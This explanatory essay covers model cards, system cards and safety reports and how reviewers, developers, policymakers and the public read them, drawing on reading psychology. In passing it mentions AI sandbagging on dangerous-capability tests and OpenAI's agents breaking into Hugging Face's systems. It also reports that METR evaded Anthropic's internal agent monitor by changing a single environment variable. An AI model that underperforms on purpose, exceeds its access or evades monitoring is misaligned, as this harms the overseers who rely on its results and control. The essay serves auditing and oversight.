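# Designing model cards and safety reports for human reviewers

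## What model cards, system cards and safety reports are

Model cards, system cards and safety reports are documents in which AI developers describe what a model can do, how they tested it and why they think its risks are acceptable. A model card, the oldest and shortest kind, is a structured document that gives one model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card covers a model as the developer deploys it, including its safeguards, and describes the safety tests and the reasons for release. In a safety report, the developer makes a case for how large a model's risks are and whether they are acceptable. Developers publish some safety reports as "risk reports" and file others with regulators as "model reports".

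All of these documents rely on evaluations. An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour whose result serves as evidence. For example, before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests AI models, had access to it for ten business days and set it five tasks to learn how much it might speed up AI research. One task was a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A reviewer is a regulator, auditor, outside researcher or other reader who judges whether a document's claims have support and whether anything is missing. Most reviewers never see the tests themselves and have only the write-up to judge.

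### The 2019 model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018; conference version 2019), Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a standard record, so that people could compare candidate models on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual performance scores. They intended the record for developers, prospective users, and policymakers and regulators who need to know what questions to ask about a model.

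*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the proposed card's nine sections in order: model details, intended use, factors across which results may vary, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that model details include the release date, version, type of model, licence and a contact for the people responsible. The metrics section covers how the developer measured performance, and the two data sections cover what the developer tested the model on and what the model learned from. Ethical considerations include any use of sensitive data, the risks the developer foresaw and what it did about them.

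The more original idea is in the "factors" and "quantitative analyses" sections. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to break their results down by cultural, demographic or physical group, by conditions of use, and by combinations of these, and to explain why they chose those groupings. A good average score can hide a smile detector's poor results on one age group. The paper's two worked examples are a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments.

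*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) gives the intended length of a model card as a page or two. That is realistic for a smile detector, which does one thing and can be wrong in a small number of ways, but much less so for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and operates a computer, because such a model has no single task whose error rate the card could report.

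### From one model to a whole system

*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, describes a different gap. A product such as a content feed contains many models, with one model's output becoming another's input, and some steps involve ordinary software or human reviewers. A separate card for each model would not explain how the feed ranks a post.

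In response, Procope and colleagues proposed the system card. It opens with a single page that gives a short description of the system, its purpose, its authors and version, and a diagram of its components. From there the reader can open the model cards of the individual models, or a summary of how the parts without machine learning perform. The card can also trace one real input through the system step by step, and may let the reader change the input to see what happens. Procope and colleagues acknowledged that somebody has to draw the diagram by hand and redraw it whenever a component changes, and that a good account of how a system works also helps people who want to attack it.

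Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use "system card" to mean a long report on one new model, with chapters of test results and no clickable diagram at the front. Usage is inconsistent even within a company. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction of "model card" to "system card" on page 13, but another entry still refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

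That changelog also records a further document, a separate Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6. Anthropic published it on February 10, 2026, and added links to it in the system card, which was already out. The roles of the two types of document have since become clearer. A risk report sets out the company's ongoing argument about how dangerous its models are, and each new system card explains how the latest model changes that argument.

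### How long the documents have become

Anthropic's system cards have generally grown longer. The joint card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, is 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *System Card*. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives 150 pages for that November's card, and *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives 212 for the card of February 2026. The Claude Mythos Preview card, released in April, has 244 pages according to *Overview*, a wiki about that card. The Claude Opus 4.7 card followed nine days later with 232, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos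 5 the System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

So the length grew more than sevenfold in about sixteen months. These are bloggers' counts, and pages are a crude measure, since a page may hold one chart or five hundred words, but the cards clearly got longer, at least up to June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is shorter, with the last entry in its contents list on page 210. That need not mean there is less to read, because the card refers the reader to the Risk Report of August 2026 for the full argument on alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) and includes only about three pages on what has changed.

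Anthropic is an outlier, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the major cards in his newsletter as they appear, finds OpenAI's much thinner, and in *GPT 5.5* he calls that model's card "stingy" after Anthropic's for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. OpenAI also divides its material differently. Its page of recent documents, *Deployment safety*, lists both full system cards and addenda, some of which introduce a new model. For example, the document for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, so anyone reviewing Terra presumably has to start with Astra's card.

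Google, where the model card began, has kept closer to the original. Google's *Model Cards* describes the company's current cards as technical documents for developers and other technical readers, with some use for regulators and end users. The cards keep several of the categories from the first proposal and add an assessment of risks, mitigations and safety. Google holds that no single format suits every model, and it sometimes places the card inside a longer technical report. This flexibility makes models harder to compare. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a standard record so that readers could make such comparisons, but a reviewer who takes one card each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic today will be comparing three different kinds of document.

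### Inside a current system card

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a typical example of a long card. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic sells it to everyone as Fable, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted organisations access to it as Mythos, with looser safeguards. The card's parts come in this order.

| Part | Pages | What it is for |
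|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | 2–5 | Main findings of each chapter and the overall risk judgements |
| Contents | 6–10 | Four levels of numbered headings, some with a fifth |
| 1. Introduction | 11–13 | Training data in outline; which versions of the model Anthropic tested; the role of outside testers |
| 2. RSP evaluations | 14–44 | Catastrophic risks under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, alignment |
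| 3. Cyber | 45–58 | Hacking ability, and how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Replies to harmful requests; child safety, mental health, political bias |
| 5. Agentic safety | 77–89 | Behaviour when the model acts through software, including its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what it reads |
| 6. Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Signs of deception, rule-breaking or evasion of oversight, and the reliability of the tests for them |
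| 7. Model welfare | 139–165 | The model's apparent preferences and signs of distress |
| 8. Capabilities | 166–205 | Scores in coding, mathematics, professional work and science |
| 9. Appendix | 206 on | Interview questions and a list of blocked websites |

The introduction is important for interpreting the scores. In it, Anthropic explains that it ran most of the evaluations itself and tested either Fable or Mythos, depending on the purpose. Readers need to know which model was tested to understand what a score means. Even a careful reader could be confused by the descriptions of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the model with "more permissive safeguards" on page 2 and a model that "has no safeguards" on page 12. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic switched off the remaining safeguards for its tests, but someone who reads only one of those pages will get a different idea of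 what customers receive than someone who reads only the other.

Chapter order also separates related material. The results on chemical and biological weapons end on page 32, but the alignment chapter doesn't discuss whether the model may have deliberately held back in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, until page 131. A reviewer needs that discussion to judge how far to trust the weapons results.

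Anthropic has kept to this plan. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's walkthrough, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that chapters 2 to 6 kept their numbers and subjects. He reports that the account of training had not meaningfully changed.

### From a test result to a safety claim

The most important judgements in such a card concern capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by the developer, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judges that Mythos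 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledges some uncertainty about this.

To show that a model falls below a threshold, testers must first try hard to get it to reach that threshold. This effort, called elicitation, may include giving the model tools, better prompts or extra attempts. Testers may also use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a task scores low even if it is capable of doing it. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive, because scores on the test had apparently reached their upper limit and the campaign targeted simulated people.

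Those are respectable reasons, but they also show how much judgement it takes to get from a score to a verdict. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the card for Mythos 5.2. He agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have changed the company's mind. On automated AI research, he disagrees with the verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported that the company's internal measures showed no sustained, AI-attributable doubling in the pace of development. By November, Mowshowitz could cite a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is close enough to a doubling that the verdict depends a good deal on how the speed-up is measured.

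The end result is a safety claim, a statement that a risk is absent, low or controlled. In the claim "The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low", the meaning depends mostly on the word "low", which Anthropic has changed more than once. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a correction to the summary, from "low" to "very low". In the September card, the company went back to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A day after the date on its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model. Because cards can change after publication, anyone who cites one should note which version they read.

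Outside testing can strengthen a safety claim, though perhaps by less than a summary suggests. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that external testers' findings were consistent with its conclusion on AI research. METR, whose summary appears in the card, says it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR also says Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

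### Who has to publish, and who receives the result

Some of these documents are now backed by law. Anthropic says in its September card that its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The California act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report is mainly for the public, and a system card or model card can serve as the report. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks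 and report serious incidents to the state.

The European code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send a model report to the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission, before they bring a model with systemic risk to market. In the report, they must justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable. They don't have to publish the full report, so the AI Office may have a more detailed document than the system card available to outside researchers.

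## What reviewers need and what other readers need

A programmer choosing a model for an app and a reviewer at the AI Office may read much the same information. The programmer wants to use the developer's claims, but the reviewer has to decide whether anybody should rely on them.

### The reviewer's task, step by step

For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has not reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. To review that judgement, a person has to do roughly the following.

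1. Identify the claim. "Has not reached CB-2" is much narrower than "is safe", and it is compatible with Anthropic's other judgement that the model has reached CB-1. The reviewer needs the exact wording, the version of the model it covers and any hedge attached to it.
2. Find the evidence. Some of the weapons results in the September card probably matter more to the verdict than others, so the reviewer has to work out which tests Anthropic relied on.
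3. Judge the test. Which model did the testers use, how hard did they try to bring out its abilities, and what score would have led to the opposite verdict? Part of the answer is in the discussion of sandbagging, in another chapter.
4. Look for what is missing. Nothing on the page marks an absent test, so the reviewer needs a list from somewhere else, such as the developer's own policy, the previous card or a rival's card.
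5. Compare the result with the previous model and with the developer's own rules. A score may have risen while the verdict stayed the same, or the developer may have replaced a test or reworded a threshold.
6. Reach a decision. A regulator can accept the justification or ask for more, an auditor can list the claims they are willing to vouch for, and an outside researcher can publish an objection. "Impossible to tell from this document" is also a legitimate finding.

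Reviewers will go through these steps more than once, because when they find that a test from the last card is missing (step 5), they have to go back and look for its replacement (step 2). The order of the steps is based on reasoning about the task, since none of the reader studies described below observed anyone checking a safety claim in a frontier system card.

Developers leave some things out on purpose, which complicates Step 4. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A threat model describes how an attacker might use the system, so publishing it in full could help an attacker. Outside readers can't tell a responsible omission from a convenient one unless the developer explains what kind of thing it left out and why.

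### What a document review can establish

A reviewer who does all six steps well still has only the developer's account. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Close reading can't answer these questions because they depend on events the reader did not see.

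Readers can still tell which claims the company has committed itself to, whether those claims agree with one another, and whether the stated evidence would support them if it were accurate. They can also check whether the company followed its own rules, at least by its own account. This is enough for a serious dispute. Mowshowitz, for example, needed only a public METR estimate to contest Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research.

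Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, based on how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. They place the best current work at level 1, the lowest, and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach it.

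To reach higher levels of assurance, auditors would need records that companies do not publish. Brundage and colleagues list access to the model's internals, training details, figures on how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, go further and recommend that evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they could read agent logs and incident reports and ask staff about them.

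In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting in the software environment) made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so someone reading a system card could not have found it.

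The other example came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for people to download. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first set had limitations. A reviewer working from documents would want to ask the same questions. If a developer prints three worrying transcripts in a card, the reader needs to know how many the developer examined and how it picked those three.

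On-site access also has limits. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Both papers also argue for more outside access, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that do such assessments. But reading could not have revealed the monitoring flaw, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

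The document still matters because most reviewers will never have internal access. Without publishing anything sensitive, a developer could add how many transcripts it examined, how it chose the ones it quotes, and which records an auditor could ask to see. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop holding. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. Both ideas would work just as well in a system card.

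### Reading for what is new

The six steps do not quite capture how Mowshowitz reads. In his walkthrough of the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, he noted that the account of training was much the same as before, and went into detail on the verdicts he disputed. He has read the earlier cards, so he can move quickly over the parts he expects.

This is an efficient way to read a document that comes out every few weeks in a slightly different form. Newcomers can't do it because they can't tell which text is new and which is carried over from earlier versions. Developers could help by marking what they have changed since the last card, in the tests as well as the results.

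This is risky even for the expert, because small edits are easiest to miss in familiar text. Some of them matter a great deal in these documents, like the change from "low" to "very low" in Anthropic's description of misalignment risk. Mowshowitz is also only one reader, and he writes for an audience that wants the news. A regulator may have to check the unchanged parts too, if only to confirm that they are still true of the new model.

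### Developers choosing a model

Much of the direct evidence on other readers dates from 2022 to 2024. It concerns much shorter documents, often about a model with one narrow task, so it applies only loosely to a 200-page card.

A developer choosing a model starts from their own product. They check the intended use and the licence, look for the test results closest to their task, find out where the model fails, try it on a few of their own cases, and compare it with the alternatives before picking one. In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) watched 23 people work through the middle steps of this process. The participants were 17 designers, three researchers and three product managers, mostly from one large technology company. Each had up to 25 minutes to invent a feature for a microblogging site whose users were sharing articles they had not understood. They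 had to use a ready-made model that summarises text, and they thought aloud while they worked. They were given a document about the model and 20 examples of its output to help them understand it.

The participants wanted to understand the model so they could generate ideas and drop the risky ones, design differently for different conditions (one person used the summaries only for longer articles), decide what to tell users, and argue the users' case within their own team. They asked for information that the document lacked, including results broken down by type of article, a description of typical outputs, and a measure of the model's confidence.

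Only five of the 23 readers said that they understood the model well. The main obstacle was working out what the results meant for their own users, rather than technical language. For example, when they read that the model did worse on unstructured articles, they had to figure out which of their users shared such articles and what harm might follow.

The five participants who felt they understood the model well were not the most thorough readers, either. Three of them were among the six participants with the least experience of designing for AI, and five of those six had skipped looking through several examples. Of the 17 more experienced participants, two skipped this step and two felt they understood the model well. These numbers are tiny, and Liao and colleagues do not generalise from them, but the pattern is a reason not to judge a document by asking readers whether they found it clear.

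For Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022), eight respondents, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, ranked the sections of a model card by the order in which they read them and again by the order in which they write them. The section on bias, risks and limitations came second in both rankings, and respondents put it among the hardest to write. Both rankings closely followed the order in which the questionnaire listed the sections, so respondents may largely have been repeating that order. The result is therefore weak evidence that risks belong near the top of every card.

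*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from a much larger group. It surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026 about which kinds of information they would find most useful in different situations. When builders had to choose between models, 77% put at least one item about governance, such as an independent audit or information on training data, among their top three, compared with 56% in an everyday scenario where they only had to judge an answer. Policymakers showed no such shift, but their "professional" scenario still asked them to judge a chatbot's answer, as an ordinary user would. Smith and colleagues take these results as a sign that the structure of the task matters alongside the person's role.

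### Policymakers, journalists and the public

Policymakers want to know what could go wrong and for whom, whether the company followed its own rules and the law, whether anyone independent checked, and whether the rules need to change. They rarely need to decide whether a particular test was sound.

*Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people close to this role, held in the second half of 2023. Six came from law and regulation and 13 from civil society groups. The participants first described their ideal document. Each then chose an existing type of document from a list that included Google's model cards and Meta's system cards, and thought aloud while reading a completed example.

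The participants mostly wanted to know about things outside the model. Accuracy scores, which fill much of a typical card, did not reassure them. One said, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." An attorney reading a card for a face recognition model objected that it separated the model from its uses, "which is where the harms happen". A researcher reading Meta's system card for the Instagram feed, which gave examples of the rules for ranking posts, wanted the full list and suspected that the company had chosen the dullest ones to show. Others wanted to know who had framed the problem the model was meant to solve, or what the people who labelled its data had been paid.

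Kawakami and colleagues did the study while working at or with Microsoft, and some people they approached refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. The researchers suspect that their sample therefore leans towards people who view the industry favourably, which makes the criticism more striking.

*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a 2024 brief by Brooks, Huang and Mace for the Aspen Strategy Group, proposed a separate card for policymakers. It would cover the model's purpose, where its data came from, its performance, its known limitations and risks, its effects on society and its foreign competitors. No policymakers tested the proposal. The brief's best argument for it is the example of a popular model trained on data collected by the non-profit LAION. The model's card warned of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". It did not mention that a 2023 study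 had found child sexual abuse material in a LAION dataset, or that LAION's filter for harmful content had caught only four of 12 cases in a check of 3,000 image and caption pairs. A legislator could have acted on either fact, but could do very little with the card's warning.

None of these studies cover journalists as a group, so their needs have to be inferred from their work. A journalist looks for what is new or alarming, checks the conditions under which it happened, asks the company and a critic about it, and publishes, often on the day of release. At that speed, journalists can publish an error before the company corrects it. Anyone who quoted the Mythos Preview card on its first day may have repeated the misattributed quotation that Anthropic removed the next day. A model's strange behavior in a test also makes a good story, and people will repeat it without its context if the test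 is described in another chapter.

Members of the public have simpler questions. They want to know whether someone is using the system on them, whether it can hurt them, what happens to their data, and who is responsible for it. Few of them look for the answers in a system card. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 29% of end-users knew of or had used system cards, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. The figures for model cards were similar. These end-users all used generative AI in their main role, so awareness is presumably lower among people who are affected by it but don't use it.

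What such readers want also depends on the stakes. In an everyday scenario, 12% of end-users put limits on what the system is suitable for among their top three choices, compared with 44% in a scenario about health. Twenty end-users also took part in a focus group, where one asked about the companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

The table summarizes these needs. The entries for reviewers and journalists are based mainly on what their tasks involve, and the other entries are based partly on the studies.

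| Reader | Question | Needed element | Harmful element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Does the evidence support the claim? | Exact claim, test conditions, the score that would have changed the verdict, changes since the last model | A verdict without a criterion; examples with no account of how the developer chose them |
| Developer choosing a model | Will it work for my users? | Results by type of input, typical outputs, known failures, licence | One average score |
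| Policymaker | Who could come to harm, and are the rules adequate? | Context of use, who made which decisions, who checked | Unexplained jargon; vague warnings |
| Journalist | What is new, and is it true? | Dated version, test conditions beside each striking result, a contact | An anecdote far from the description of its test |
| Member of the public | Can this hurt me, and who answers for it? | Limits on use, treatment of personal data, a way to complain | Warnings that shift responsibility to the user |

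### One document for every reader

There is a good case for giving everyone the same document. If the regulator, the press and the customers all read one text, the developer can't reassure the public in one version and hedge in another. Having only one version to cite and correct is also useful, because even a single card can need its risk verdict corrected after publication. Readers also share some priorities. End-users, builders and policymakers in the survey by Smith and colleagues all ranked accuracy and privacy as what matters most to them in AI tools. Some of the designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed valued documentation as a shared reference for themselves and the engineers.

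Reviewers need to know the test conditions, but that much detail will overwhelm most other readers. Some of what regulators most need is also unsafe to publish, so a single document for everyone would have to leave it out.

Vocabulary is a subtler problem, because rewriting a model card in plain language can change its content. Brooks and colleagues rewrote a passage from Meta's card for its language model Llama 3.1. Their version is far easier to read, but it omits the size of the training data (about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text) and the figure of more than 25 million synthetic examples. It also adds a statement that no humans manually monitor the base model's training, which is not in the passage they quote from Meta. They accept that the plain version would not be enough for researchers, but the added statement is a problem for policymakers too, who might well build an argument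 on it. Someone has to check the claims in a plain-language version against the original.

The developer also writes the document partly to persuade readers that releasing the model is justified. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a long chapter of capability results that will interest customers at least as much as regulators. Several participants in the study by Kawakami and colleagues thought that companies use such documents to head off stricter regulation, and that company lawyers discourage any admission of a known harm. These are outsiders' suspicions, but companies do have an incentive to act this way. A reviewer expects some advocacy and can allow for it, but a member of the public who wants advice on whether to trust a chatbot may not.

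So no single document can serve all of these readers well, but separate documents can make the same claims. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, with the full report going to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. Smith and colleagues want developers to publish the same information in forms that more people can use. To address the accountability argument for a single document, each version should give the risk verdict in the same words, identify the model version and the date, and state what it leaves out.

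## How people read and integrate a long technical document

To check a safety claim, a reviewer usually has to combine facts from different pages, and often from different documents. Psychologists call this integration and have studied it for decades, mostly with texts far shorter than a system card. Their work suggests several points where it can fail.

Take an invented example. A developer releases an AI system called Model M with a system card of about 200 pages. Four statements bear on whether Model M matches human experts at some dangerous task:

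- On page 3, in the summary, the developer writes that Model M "does not reach the expert threshold".
- In its safety framework, a separate document, the developer defines the expert threshold as the experts' median score.
- On page 61, the developer reports that the model answered 48 of 100 questions correctly and that the experts' median was 50%.
- On page 139, the developer notes that it ran the test on an earlier version of the model, without tools.

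No two of these four statements contradict each other, but the claim on page 3 lacks support, and a reader can see why only by combining all four.

### From words to a situation

In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson describe reading as work on several levels. Readers decode the text by recognising the words and working out the grammar. They combine word meanings into small units called propositions, link the propositions that refer to the same thing, and group them into topics. The result is the textbase, which contains what the text states and little else.

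To understand a text more deeply, readers have to add what they already know and build a situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes. (The term is unrelated to AI models.) Kintsch and Rawson give the example of a passage about heart valves. A reader who has only the textbase could recite the passage and say that it is about valves, but could not draw correct conclusions about how the heart works without a mental picture of its chambers.

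Page 61 reports a score of 48 out of 100, against 50%. Readers can easily take in that statement, which is the textbase. Building a situation model, an understanding of the test behind the score, takes more effort because it has to include which version of Model M answered the questions, what software it could use, and whether a different set-up would have changed the score. Kintsch and Rawson warn that people reading unfamiliar material are too easily satisfied with a reasonably accurate textbase.

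### Where the steps fail

Skilled readers rarely have trouble decoding ordinary prose, although a page full of abbreviations can slow anyone down. Graesser and Zwaan write that readers mostly retain the exact words of only the clause they are reading, and after that keep a simplified version of its meaning. This matters more in a safety document than in a novel, because a good deal can depend on one word. By page 61, a reader of Model M's card probably remembers that the model is below expert level, but may well have forgotten the word "threshold", which was the only hint that a definition exists in another document.

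Readers also have to link each sentence to what came before. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, proposed that people read in cycles because working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is small. Readers take in a few propositions at a time and carry only some of them forward. If the next few share a person, object or idea with those, readers accept the text as coherent and go on. If nothing matches, they have to search back through everything they have read, in memory or on the page. If that fails, they have to infer a connection. Both searching and inferring take a lot of effort.

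On this account, readers have no reason to search when a sentence fits its surroundings. The note on page 139 presumably sits among other details of how the developer ran its tests, so readers have no reason to turn back to page 3. Names can also mislead readers, who will naturally take "the model" on page 61 to mean the Model M of page 3, although the developer tested an earlier version. Kintsch and van Dijk knew that a shared reference does not prove that two passages belong together, but they used it because it usually works and is easy to check.

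Memory also limits which ideas readers connect. Kintsch and Rawson put the capacity of short-term memory at about four chunks, and write that reading a text will not link two ideas that are never in working memory at the same time. In a short article, a reader has a fair chance of holding two related facts in mind together by accident, but in Model M's card, 78 pages separate the score from the note about the version.

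Even readers who have both facts in mind may not draw the conclusion. Many people who are told that Fred is taller than Mary and that Mary is taller than Tim won't work out how Fred compares with Tim unless somebody asks, because they can understand both sentences without doing so. Similarly, a reader can understand from page 139 that the developer tested an earlier version and never ask how this affects the claim in the summary.

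### How the first claim colours the rest

Readers use prior knowledge to fill many of the gaps in a text, and that knowledge also influences how they interpret it. Kintsch's *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (1988) describes this process in two phases, called the construction-integration model. In the construction phase, the words bring to mind associations, relevant or not. In the integration phase (a narrower use of the word than the one above), ideas that fit together strengthen one another and the rest fade. *Building mental models from multiple texts*, by Saux, Britt and colleagues, gives the example of the word "spade" in a story about a poker game. The word may briefly suggest a garden tool as well as a playing card, but a skilled reader soon settles on the card.

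*An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension* (Kintsch, 2005) explains that readers who have a pattern in mind will at first interpret ambiguous material to fit it, though the pattern is one constraint among many and doesn't bias them irrevocably. For example, someone who has already read that Model M falls short will probably see a score of 48 against 50 as a shortfall, while someone without that expectation may see a near tie.

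The order of a text also affects what readers take to be its main idea. Kintsch and Rawson describe an experiment by Kieras in which people read short texts and then wrote down the main idea. Their answers tended to reflect the first sentence, even when it did not express the theme. System cards usually begin with the developer's own verdict, so readers may give it too much weight when they work out the main point.

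Later corrections often fail to undo a first impression. Saux and colleagues recount a study in which people read that negligent storage of flammable materials had caused a warehouse fire, then read a correction saying there had been no such materials. When asked about the cause, they still mentioned the materials, even though they remembered the correction. Richter and Singer (2017) likewise find that readers often fail to revise their understanding when they should.

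However, readers can notice a conflict with something they read several sentences earlier, even without being told to look for one. In another experiment that Saux and colleagues describe, people slowed down when a character ordered a cheeseburger, because they had read earlier that the character was a strict vegetarian. But that conflict is obvious. If a test used an earlier version without tools, readers will see a conflict with the claim on page 3 only if they have already worked out that the claim depends on that test.

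### Keeping track of who said what

The task is harder because the expert threshold is defined in a separate document. Saux and colleagues point out that readers are less likely to connect texts they read at different times and places. Texts by different writers also vary in structure and style. Words like "however" or "this result", which link the parts of one text, can't easily link one document to another.

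Britt, Rouet and other psychologists developed the documents model to explain how readers make sense of several texts that may disagree. According to the model, readers form a mental picture of the subject that can include several versions of it. They also form an intertext model, a memory of who wrote each text, what kind of text it is, why it was written, which statements came from it, and whether it supports or contradicts the others. Saux and colleagues give the example of a forest fire that a newspaper blames on human exploitation of the forest and a government describes as natural. The two accounts conflict, but a reader can keep both in mind by remembering which source gave which.

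*Effects of context and discrepancy when reading multiple documents* describes two ways to fall short of this. Some readers keep a separate picture of each document and never connect them. A reviewer who does this with Model M may know the framework's definition and the score but never compare the two. Other readers blend everything into a "mush model" and lose track of where each fact came from. They might remember "Model M scored 48" as a plain fact about the released model.

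Readers of a system card are especially likely to lose track of who wrote what, because the card looks like the work of one author but often isn't. For example, Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 includes a summary by METR, and a reader who forgets which sentences were METR's may wrongly conclude that METR confirmed Anthropic's verdict on the threshold.

In the classic study of this skill, in 1991, Sam Wineburg gave historians and high school students documents about an episode in the American Revolution. The historians, unlike the students, looked at who had written each document, compared the documents with one another, and judged them against what they knew of the period. The review *Measuring Multiple Text Integration* cites later research suggesting that the task is hard even for college students. *More Than (Single) Text Comprehension?* explains that when sources conflict, students may ignore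 the conflict, reconcile the accounts, or accept that the sources differ. A reviewer can't stop at accepting the difference, because somebody has to find out which source is right.

### Reading with a question in mind

Everything so far assumes a reader who works through the text in order and wants to understand it. Reviewers usually have a more specific goal. *RESOLV* (Rouet, Britt and Durik, 2017), short for "reading as problem solving", accounts for such goals by starting with what happens before reading. It builds on the documents model but is mainly about goals. Readers first form an idea of their situation and then of the task, with goals and a plan, and both guide what they read and how.

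In RESOLV, readers decide whether they need to look anything up, which *RESOLV Processing Decisions* (Britt, Rouet and Durik) calls the "need external?" decision. Readers can easily get this wrong. A reviewer who feels sure what "expert threshold" means has no reason to open the framework, and an experienced reviewer may feel surer than a newcomer, having seen the phrase in other companies' cards. Readers also weigh the effort of further reading against what they expect to gain. Once a reviewer sees on page 61 that 48 is less than 50, the expected gain from another 78 pages looks small.

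Other people can also set a reader's goal by giving relevance instructions, which specify what matters for the reader's task. In *Relevance and goal-focusing in text processing* (2007), McCrudden and Schraw distinguish four kinds: instructions that pick out particular parts of a text, questions that ask for explanations, a perspective to read from, and a general purpose. A reviewer's checklist would mostly contain the first kind.

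These instructions improve memory for the relevant material but somewhat weaken memory for the rest. In the first experiment in *The effect of relevance instructions on reading time and learning*, people read a scientific text sentence by sentence on a computer. They learned sentences better when their instructions had made them relevant, and did not spend longer on them. Readers for whom the same sentences were not relevant learned them less well and took longer over them. A second experiment, with a narrative text, gave the same results.

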